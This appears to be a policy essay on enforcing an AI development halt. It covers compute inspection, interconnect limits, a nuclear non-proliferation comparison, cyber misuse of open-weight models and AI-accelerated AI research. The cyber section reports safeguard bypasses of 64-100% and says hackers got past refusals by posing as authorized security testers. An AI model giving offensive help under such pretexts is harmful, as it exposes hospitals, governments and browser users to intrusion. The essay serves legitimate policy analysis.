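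Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so inspectors would have a manageable number of owners to deal with. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-funded AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's total, so inspectors would also need to know what the owners' other customers were doing.

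Most proposals would let people keep using existing models, which makes inspection harder. A reader of *Is a pause enforceable?* pointed out that if chips are allowed to run at all, an inspector has to work out what they are running.

In one approach that Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors would check whether a site's declared activities account for all the computation its chips performed. They would estimate the total from electricity use, then rerun samples of the declared work to see whether they got the same results. If a company hid a large training run among its customers' requests, the declared work would account for less computation than the estimated total.

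With a lower cap, inspectors would have to detect training runs that use a smaller share of a site's computing capacity. Epoch estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, which at 40% of full speed could perform almost 9 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use about 11% of that capacity, while a run of 10^24 would use about 0.01%, far too little to show up in an approximate measurement of electricity use. To enforce a low cap at such a site, inspectors would have to distinguish between kinds of work.

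### Limiting the connections between chips

One way to greatly slow large-scale training while still allowing ordinary use is to tightly limit how much data groups of chips can exchange. Large-scale training usually spreads many copies of a model across a data center. Each copy learns from different data, and after every step the copies share their adjustments to stay identical. When people use a finished model, each copy can answer requests without contacting the others.

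Training a model requires far more network traffic than using it to answer users. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 as an example. The adjustments to its 671 billion parameters from one training step take up about 1.3 terabytes. If each group of chips has to send and receive that much every ten seconds, it needs about 270 gigabytes per second. When the same model is answering users, a group of 72 chips needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second, nearly 200,000 times less.

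Sarbakysh and Moskvin then measured traffic between two connected machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. Training two small language models produced 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, averaged over several minutes. Text generation produced about 10 kilobytes per second, and image generation, the most demanding ordinary use they tried, reached about 700 kilobytes per second. They therefore proposed an alarm threshold of 1 megabyte per second. They also tested a training method that cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but its bursts still set off the alarm.

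The experiment supports the basic idea, but it used only four chips, far fewer than a frontier data center has. The monitoring software also ran on the machines it was checking, so a dishonest owner could easily falsify its reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, in which much of the time goes to producing answers and relatively little to adjusting the model's parameters. This omission is important because developers now depend heavily on this kind of training.

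The limit would still allow training, though Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a reasonable one would slow it by a factor of about 100. At that speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need almost 800 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only about 290 days to reach 10^24. The limit also has no effect on training within a single closely connected group of chips. The limit would strongly hinder an attempt to exceed the frontier at a declared site, but inspectors would need something else to enforce MIRI's cap.

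Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three rely on technology: security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that violators could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers have built and tested much better versions.

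Finding a violation is also useful only if someone can stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's inspections, whether legal and commercial objections would block the inspections, and what response to a forbidden run would deter the next one.

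## The nuclear record: spreading enrichment technology under a ban on new weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a ban that must hold while the means to break it spread. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, except for five countries that had tested one before 1967. It lets the others enrich uranium for power stations, with the same kind of machine that could enrich it for a bomb. Any number of countries can therefore legally get close to being able to build a bomb, much as skeptics of an AI halt expect developers to get close to the limit it sets.

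### Countries that could build a bomb

A bomb needs either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors use 3 to 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Making this material is far harder than turning it into a device or fitting the device to a missile. A country that can make the material but has no weapon has nuclear latency.

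A latent country can be very close to a bomb, because most of the enrichment work comes early. Enriching uranium to 5% takes about two thirds of the effort needed to reach 90%, and enriching it to 20% takes about nine tenths.

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists the plants that countries built between 1939 and 2012 to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. It reports that 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons and 10 of them went on to do so. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) raises the count to 33 countries, with about 250 sites.

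The low share of countries that built weapons is less reassuring than it seems, because it rises to half among those that could make enough material for a bomb. In a review of Fuhrmann's book, Lodgaard, of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, reports that 13 of the 33 countries could make only laboratory quantities of material. Another ten could make enough for at least one bomb but did not build weapons, and the remaining ten built them.

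Most of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons did so before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and, by most accounts, Israel had weapons by then. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea followed, though South Africa later dismantled its arsenal and joined the treaty. North Korea is the only country to have joined the treaty and then tested a weapon.

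Enrichment and plutonium plants have also spread less than AI has. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that the number of countries operating them had stayed fairly constant since the early 1970s, and that the number of plants peaked in 1987, when 22 countries were running 99. The number of AI developers at GPT-5's level, by contrast, rose from one to about seven in less than ten months. The nuclear ban has never been tested by growth like that, although the number of countries that could have built a plant did grow.

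### Kemp's case against relying on supply controls

In 1945, enriching uranium took an enormous factory. The gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the heavier isotope from the lighter one, made enrichment far cheaper. According to R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), by the 1960s a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014, it might have cost as little as $20 million.

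The smallest enrichment plant a country could use to break the ban became small enough to hide. Skeptics of an AI halt predict the same change for training runs.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled materials, and that a secret program would be extremely hard to detect. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on declassified American and British government studies. His team also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and many, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon.

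If nearly every country could build a bomb but few have, lack of technology cannot explain most of the restraint. Kemp attributes it mainly to motives. Many countries face no serious threat and value their economic and security ties with the United States more than a bomb. Many also accept the norm against nuclear weapons, and most seem content to have the option of building one.

That option can be useful in itself. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025) gives the example of Spain, which in 1973 showed the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, a study of how quickly it could build a bomb. The implied message was that the United States should do more to protect Spain. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that latency made a country without nuclear weapons nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a military dispute, although they call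 the evidence preliminary.

Fuhrmann later found that the benefits of latency depend on showing restraint. After a country gained latency without racing for a bomb, its foreign policy and its rivals' became 8 to 12% more alike, judged by their votes at the United Nations, but if the country was racing, they became 10 to 32% less alike. Stopping short of a weapon can therefore be a deliberate strategy.

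### What export controls, inspections and sanctions add

Supporters of export controls can reply that the countries most eager for a bomb often could not build centrifuges by themselves. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Kemp grants that technical barriers can worsen the kind of institutional weaknesses that seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

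The same cases show the limits of export controls. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, trace the spread of centrifuge technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The controls made secret programs slower and more expensive, but they didn't stop Pakistan from building a bomb.

Another reply is that coercion has discouraged weapons programs. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions look ineffective because they work best on countries that never start a program. Since Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s, leaders whose countries depended heavily on the United States have known that a program would bring sanctions. Only isolated governments went ahead, and sanctions rarely stopped them. Miller supports this with statistics covering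 1950 to 2000 and studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

Miller and Kemp disagree less than they seem to. Both expect countries with close ties to the United States to hold back from building nuclear weapons, Kemp because they value the ties and Miller because they fear losing them. The two motives are hard to tell apart in a government that never tried to build a bomb. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, LobeLog's review of Kemp's article, says that Kemp's case for relying less on supply controls deserves serious debate but that one article probably won't settle the question. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, two critics object that Miller, in a later book, pays too little attention to the countries that supply the technology.

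Inspections make both sanctions and norms more effective, because governments can't punish or condemn a program they don't know about. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, contribute mainly by finding and documenting violations in a way that other governments trust. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) adds that compliance is partly self-reinforcing, because years with few violations give each country more reason to expect that others will comply. Widespread cheating, in turn, encourages more cheating.

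Kemp's evidence is strong against the idea that scarce technology alone has kept the number of nuclear powers low. It is weaker against the idea that a combination of inspections, export controls and threats has done so, since these can affect whether a government wants nuclear weapons as well as whether it can build them.

### Natanz and Yongbyon

Outsiders discovered Iran's main enrichment plant early enough to act. Iran moved its enrichment work from a company site in Tehran to Natanz in the early 2000s, and the plant there became public knowledge in 2002. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in a deal with six world powers and the European Union. The deal was meant to keep Iran's breakout time at one year, according to RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026). Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, an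 amount the IAEA puts at 25 kg of uranium-235. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran went on to enrich uranium to 60%. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and other nuclear sites. The early discovery gave other governments more than two decades to negotiate, impose sanctions and use force, though it did not settle the dispute.

The world learned of North Korea's enrichment plant at Yongbyon much later, when North Korea chose to reveal it. Other governments had long suspected an enrichment program and were watching the site closely, because North Korea had already tested two plutonium bombs. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a finished hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges.

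Even now, outsiders don't know how much uranium North Korea has enriched. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that there may be other enrichment plants and cites estimates of 300 to 1,700 kg of highly enriched uranium by the start of 2024. If all of it were weapons-grade, it would be enough for roughly 11 to 60 bombs.

These two cases can't show how often secret plants escape notice. Of the 31 countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, 21 built at least one plant in secret, but the data include only plants that somebody eventually found.

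### How well the comparison fits AI

Like a nuclear weapon, a model beyond the frontier requires scarce physical equipment. AI may be easier to control, because Kemp thinks almost any country could make a basic centrifuge, while only a few factories make frontier chips and governments could track their output. A training run past the frontier in 2026 is closer in scale to Oak Ridge than to Kemp's cafeteria. Supply controls will become less effective as training gets more efficient, but the nuclear ban has lasted for decades even though enrichment equipment is hard to control.

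With both nuclear weapons and AI, there is also a gap between having the means to build what is banned and building it, and inspectors can try to measure that gap. Nuclear inspectors track enrichment levels and stockpiles, and AI inspectors could count chips and measure computation. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* describes nuclear latency as a continuum, so even in the nuclear case there is no sharp boundary between the two.

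For AI, the gap could be very short. A data center with 700,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of the one at New Carlisle, could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in around 41 days at 40% of full speed. Guaranteeing a year's warning, as the Iran deal was meant to do, would require limiting each owner to about 79,000 H100-equivalents available for such a run. Larger sites would need another safeguard, such as limits on the connections between chips.

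Software is much easier to spread than a bomb. Libya bought centrifuge parts but never produced enriched uranium for a weapon, because a buyer still has to build and operate a plant. Someone who stole the weights of a model above the cap would have the finished product and need only enough hardware to run it. One violation could therefore give many people the forbidden capability, whereas North Korea's bomb did not give anyone else a nuclear weapon.

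The commercial incentives differ too. Enriched uranium sells as reactor fuel, and RSIS expects demand to grow as countries build more reactors. That gives countries a commercial reason to acquire latency, but not to build a weapon. But an AI company could profit from going beyond the frontier, because customers pay for more capable models.

Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how much material a bomb requires. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI requires, so an AI inspector could measure how far a developer is from the legal cap but not how close it is to building a dangerous system.

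The nuclear ban also required less of the strongest countries than an AI halt would. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their weapons and built many more while discouraging other countries from getting any. According to ISSF's roundtable, the political scientist Andrew Coe argues that the two superpowers colluded in this effort. An AI halt would require the United States and China to restrain themselves too, and neither depends on a more powerful country that could threaten it with sanctions.

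The nuclear record therefore shows that a ban need not fail once many actors have the means to break it. Fuhrmann (2026) writes in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan could build a bomb quickly, but that few observers, if any, think they are trying to.

We can't infer from the nuclear record how often AI developers would defect, and a halt might fail even if they were as restrained as countries have been with nuclear weapons. Since 1970, four countries have acquired nuclear weapons, while about a dozen unarmed countries had working plants that could produce bomb material in a typical year, which gives a rate of roughly 0.6% per country per year. If seven AI developers each defected independently at that rate, the chance of at least one defection within ten years would be about a third. With 50 developers, it would be about 95%. The NPT has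 remained in force despite the four new nuclear powers, but a single successful violation might end a halt on superintelligence.

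## Tests and incidents: the harm many actors can do at the cap

Even if nobody broke a halt, many people would have models about as capable as the best that existed when it began. Most evidence on what people could do with such models concerns cyberattacks, because testers can let a model attack real software without hurting anyone, and real attackers leave traces.

### Breaking into Firefox

When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. During it, an attacker can read the fix, work out what the flaw was and use it against people who still have the old version. This used to take time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

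Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, on the six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. For each version, they gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. It succeeded against all six versions, using about $1,000 of computation for each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

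Firefox has about 200 million users and now gets an update every week. An attacker who needs at most two days to develop an exploit would have at least five days to use it before the next version came out. If the model kept succeeding, attacking every release for a year would cost about $52,000, which a criminal group could easily afford.

The first success costs much more than $1,000, though. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in all, including on preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the target. The six successes also overlap, since every attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw known from a published fix with the same unpublished flaw. The researchers told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw, and Firefox 159 fixed it on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder.

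Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them too. They don't find the failure very reassuring, because such attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

Anthropic had run a related test on Claude Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. Anthropic counted single patches, while Ament and colleagues counted whole releases, any of which could contain several useful fixes, so the results don't show that GLM-5.3 is better at building exploits. Mythos also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. Keeping code private therefore gives only partial protection against a model at that level.

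### Long attacks and weak safeguards

GLM-5.3 comes close to the best closed models at some hacking tasks and falls far behind at others. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. But when the security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, it completed only three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. Real intrusions usually take many steps, so the multi-stage tests are probably a better guide to the damage a model could do with little human help.

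GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but the Firefox test supports it. In that test, Ament and colleagues described their task as a security exercise and met no refusals from any company that hosted the model, including Z.ai.

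Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the same weakness. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped with offensive cyber work without objection in a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. K3 was much worse than the leading American models at exploiting flaws in Chrome.

These abilities also become cheaper to use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. If that continued during a halt, an attacker could eventually run a model as good as the frozen frontier without a server.

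### Removing dangerous skills before release

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers by removing cyberattack material from its training before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, K3, had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

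The rest of the improvement probably came from better general skills. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model differs from K3 mainly in its post-training, which used much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. A model that gets better at writing and debugging programs is likely to get better at attacking them too. Maier cautions that Moonshot published its figures in a launch announcement, not a technical report.

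A loss of 9.5 points could still matter in a long attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each as hard as the average item on the test. A model that succeeds at each step 90.5% of the time would get through all ten in 37% of attempts, and one that succeeds 81% of the time would in 12%. The gap would be much smaller for an attacker who can retry each failed step.

One developer's restraint also does little if attackers can download a rival's model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. Z.ai then delayed the release by two weeks for more safety testing. Ament and colleagues say that K3.1 Pro, even with its hacking skills reduced, might be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like the one on Firefox.

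### Attacks in 2026

Security companies have documented several campaigns in which hackers used open-weight models, usually alongside closed ones. *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) covers four groups that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, relied mostly on versions of Claude. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes a later campaign that used ARTEX, a freely available program in which several AI agents work together to break into networks. That campaign combined DeepSeek with another commercial model.

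The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) covers an attack that exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) covers criminals who steal or lock up data and demand payment.

| Attackers | When | Models | Known reach |
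|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups | May to August | mostly Claude, also DeepSeek | at least 15 Argentine health care organizations; government targets in Brazil and Colombia |
| Vapor Panda, linked to China | October | DeepSeek and another commercial model | more than 200 organizations targeted |
| Suspected China-linked group | October | DeepSeek and Kimi, with Claude Code also installed | 25 servers in four countries |
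| Ransomware affiliates | reported in October | unnamed commercial models | an estimated 62 organizations targeted |

Hackers targeted many more organizations than they broke into. In the PHP attack, they found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, got version information from about 5,000, narrowed these to 240 targets and took control of 25. Three of the 25 were in a network affiliated with the US government. CrowdStrike says Vapor Panda broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, but Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that no government or victim is cited as confirming this.

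It's hard to tell how much the models added. Investigators of the PHP attack inferred AI assistance from the installed tools and the style of nearly 40 scripts, but this evidence doesn't show what each model did. In the ransomware campaign, a person reviewed every step. The attackers' biggest advantage was reused passwords, and one password opened a victim's remote access, servers and backups.

Open weights weren't essential to these attacks either. All four groups that CrowdStrike studied got around their models' safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorized security testing. The ransomware affiliates used the same excuse when a model refused. But nobody can withdraw a downloaded model the way a company can close a hacker's account.

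The documented cases are probably an incomplete and unusual sample. Investigators could study the four groups, Vapor Panda and the ransomware affiliates because all of them had left their own systems open to outsiders. More careful attackers would be harder to catch. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's warning that low-skilled hackers will become much more dangerous within a year. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. Its own cases do give the warning some support, since two of the four groups showed less technical skill and still broke into several targets.

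### Serious harm and catastrophe

These attacks caused or could have caused serious harm. Intruders in a hospital's network can expose patients' records and interrupt care, and intruders in a foreign ministry's network can read its secrets. None of the documented attacks came close to a catastrophe, such as killing a great many people or disabling a country's power and water for months.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. Lambert's reason was that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and little had changed more than a month after it became available to download. Others had predicted a disaster if criminals got hold of Mythos.

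In late October, developers disclosed so many critical flaws within a few days that some people called the month Black October. Lambert still largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it, and now thinks "fine" may understate how expensive and disruptive the adjustment will be. So far the trouble has mostly affected companies that run large digital products. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack, since someone with the Firefox exploit would still need people to visit the page.

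Black October was partly a wave of repairs. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a French summary written by AI agents, cites one count in which only about 4 of 16 major incidents happened that week. The others were older discoveries that became public at the same time. The summary also reports that newly cataloged flaws rose from about 4,000 a month in April to 15,000.

That increase is a poor measure of danger. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group many internally discovered bugs under one catalog number and now publishes a separate notice for each. They warn against using such counts to judge security, partly because companies don't have to catalog flaws they find themselves.

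The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. GLM-5.3 came out in August. If open-weight models at its level created a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, three months would pass without one about 99% of the time. The tests and incidents show that widely available models can contribute to serious harm, but they don't settle whether such models can cause a catastrophe.

### The defenders' head start

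Heim and Pilz argue that the biggest developers will usually encounter a dangerous capability first, because it tends to require a high level of performance. Heim and Pilz call the time before others reproduce the capability the critical period. The biggest developers can use this time to warn governments and build defenses.

Anthropic did this with Mythos, which it announced in April 2026 but made available only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about four months after the announcement. OpenAI has also used a specialized model for defense. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* reports that the company sent Mozilla the flaws with suggested fixes, and that Mozilla has begun sending updates to users.

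The head start could matter even more if a model found a mathematical weakness in the encryption that protects the internet. A careful developer could warn governments and keep the method secret while people switched to other encryption. If a less careful developer found the weakness first, defenders might learn of it from an attack.

A head start doesn't help people who install fixes late. According to Le Fil IA, OpenAI's models found the PHP flaws in August, and PHP's developers kept them secret until a fix was ready on October 21, which gave defenders about two months. Four days later, researchers observed the attack that took over 25 servers. The ransomware affiliates were still exploiting a remote-access software flaw that had been public for well over a year.

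Software makers can shorten this delay. Firefox adopted a faster release cycle in September, and Chrome now updates weekly too. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and not fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

### What a halt would change

Under a halt, the leaders could no longer build a better model to find the next set of flaws before attackers do. They would also lose their existing lead, probably within about a year, as followers caught up. But attackers' models would stop improving at the cap, which would give defenders time to deal with what those models can do.

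A made-up example shows why the extra time could be worth more than the lost advantage. Suppose each new frontier model finds 1,000 software flaws that earlier models could not. If defenders get the model four months before attackers and fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, 250 flaws are left when attackers get it.

In a race with a new model every four months, attackers gain another 250 usable flaws with each model. Once this pattern settles, they always have between about 80 and 330. Under a halt, no new set arrives, and the original 250 shrink to about 30 after six months and 4 after a year.

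A halt helps more when defenders are slow. If they need a year to fix half of the flaws, attackers in the race would eventually have up to about 3,800 flaws to exploit, while under the halt, a year after getting the model, they would have about 400. Hospitals and small firms with old equipment may be closer to this case than browser companies are.

The example leaves out some reasons the threat would not be completely fixed. Programmers would keep writing code with new flaws. Models of similar ability can also miss different flaws. The PHP Foundation said that Mythos had already analyzed the code in which OpenAI's models found the flaws, so a thorough search with one frozen model would not necessarily find everything that another could.

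Attackers could also learn to use the same models better. Some of the four groups that CrowdStrike studied had built sophisticated harnesses (software that guides a model through a long task), and all four had found ways to let their campaigns run by themselves for relatively long periods. A cap on training would not stop people from improving harnesses.

Defenders would keep some advantages even if attackers had the same models. A software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, while an outsider often has to wait for the finished product. Heim and Pilz add that large developers can afford to run more copies of a model, or run them faster. A halt that capped only training would let these developers use their computing power for defense.

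A halt may help defenders most in cryptography. NIST, the American standards agency, has already published encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. The main task is to install them across the internet, which requires time more than a smarter model. A model above the cap might find weaknesses in both old and new standards, and a successful halt would prevent anyone from building one.

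Defence is less promising in biology, where Heim and Pilz warn that attackers may have such an advantage that defenders could struggle even with better models. A company can send a software update to millions of computers in a day, but protecting a population against a new disease means developing, making and distributing vaccines or treatments. The leaders' head start is therefore worth less in biology than in software, so a halt would give up less by ending it. The time a halt gained would help only if governments used it to prepare.

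A halt might also fail to keep the biological threat from growing. Heim and Pilz note that specialized models that need little computation to train, such as ones that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host, could help someone develop a weapon. Developers could train them even under a fairly low compute cap. The cyber tests and attacks stop short of catastrophe, but they don't show whether AI helps a novice make a pathogen, so they aren't evidence that biological misuse would stop short of catastrophe too.

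## Evidence on using existing models to build stronger ones

People who have a model at the cap could use it for AI research as well as for cyberattacks. If it can find methods for building stronger models, the people who might exceed the cap could include the many who have a copy, rather than only a few.

### The loop between methods and capability

AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. Better methods make the next model more capable, and a more capable model finds new methods faster. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, where progress speeds up with no growth in staff or computation.

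Let A be the efficiency of training methods and C the capability of the best model. Existing methods affect the search for new ones directly, because past discoveries usually make the next one harder to find. They also affect it through C, because a better model is a better researcher. The strength of each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if

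(direct effect of A on the pace of improvement) + (effect of C on that pace) × (effect of A on C) > 1

If the total is 1.2, each doubling in the efficiency of methods raises the yearly improvement 2.3-fold, so the percentage growth rate rises by about 15%. If the total is 0.8, each doubling raises the yearly improvement only 1.7-fold, and the growth rate falls by about 13%. The loop still helps in that case, but the growth rate gradually falls toward zero.

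To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as

r × u × s > 1

Here r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is set at 1 because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The value of s is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when effective computation rises 2.7-fold. The remaining quantity, u, is the gain in research productivity from one more index point, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

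The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research, so the true average could be well below 9%. But the gain per point has probably been rising, which an average over more than a year would hide, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

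The 15% threshold is uncertain too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate that methods improve sixfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still triples each year, the threshold drops to about 9%, which is the same as the current estimate. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

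Even a real acceleration could be temporary if AI improves only some parts of training. Suppose two necessary steps each use half the computation. Cutting the computation for one step by 90% reduces the total by 45%, but even cutting it to zero would reduce the total by only 50%.

Tadepalli's estimate is less reassuring. In 49% of simulations, progress accelerates even when a developer's staff and the computation it uses to run AI researchers both stay fixed. Acceleration requires the rates of return for both the range of research tasks AI can do and its efficiency at them to exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for range and 1.07 for efficiency. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. Progress accelerates in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, compared with 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest.

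Tadepalli's model holds computation fixed, but it differs from a halt because the developer in it can keep training better AI systems. It also leaves out any shortage of chips for training or experiments, which a halt is meant to create.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

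The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the data understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

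Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other AI developers. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be especially useful for judging whether a halt would work, because a developer with few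 chips would probably run into bottlenecks that Anthropic can avoid.

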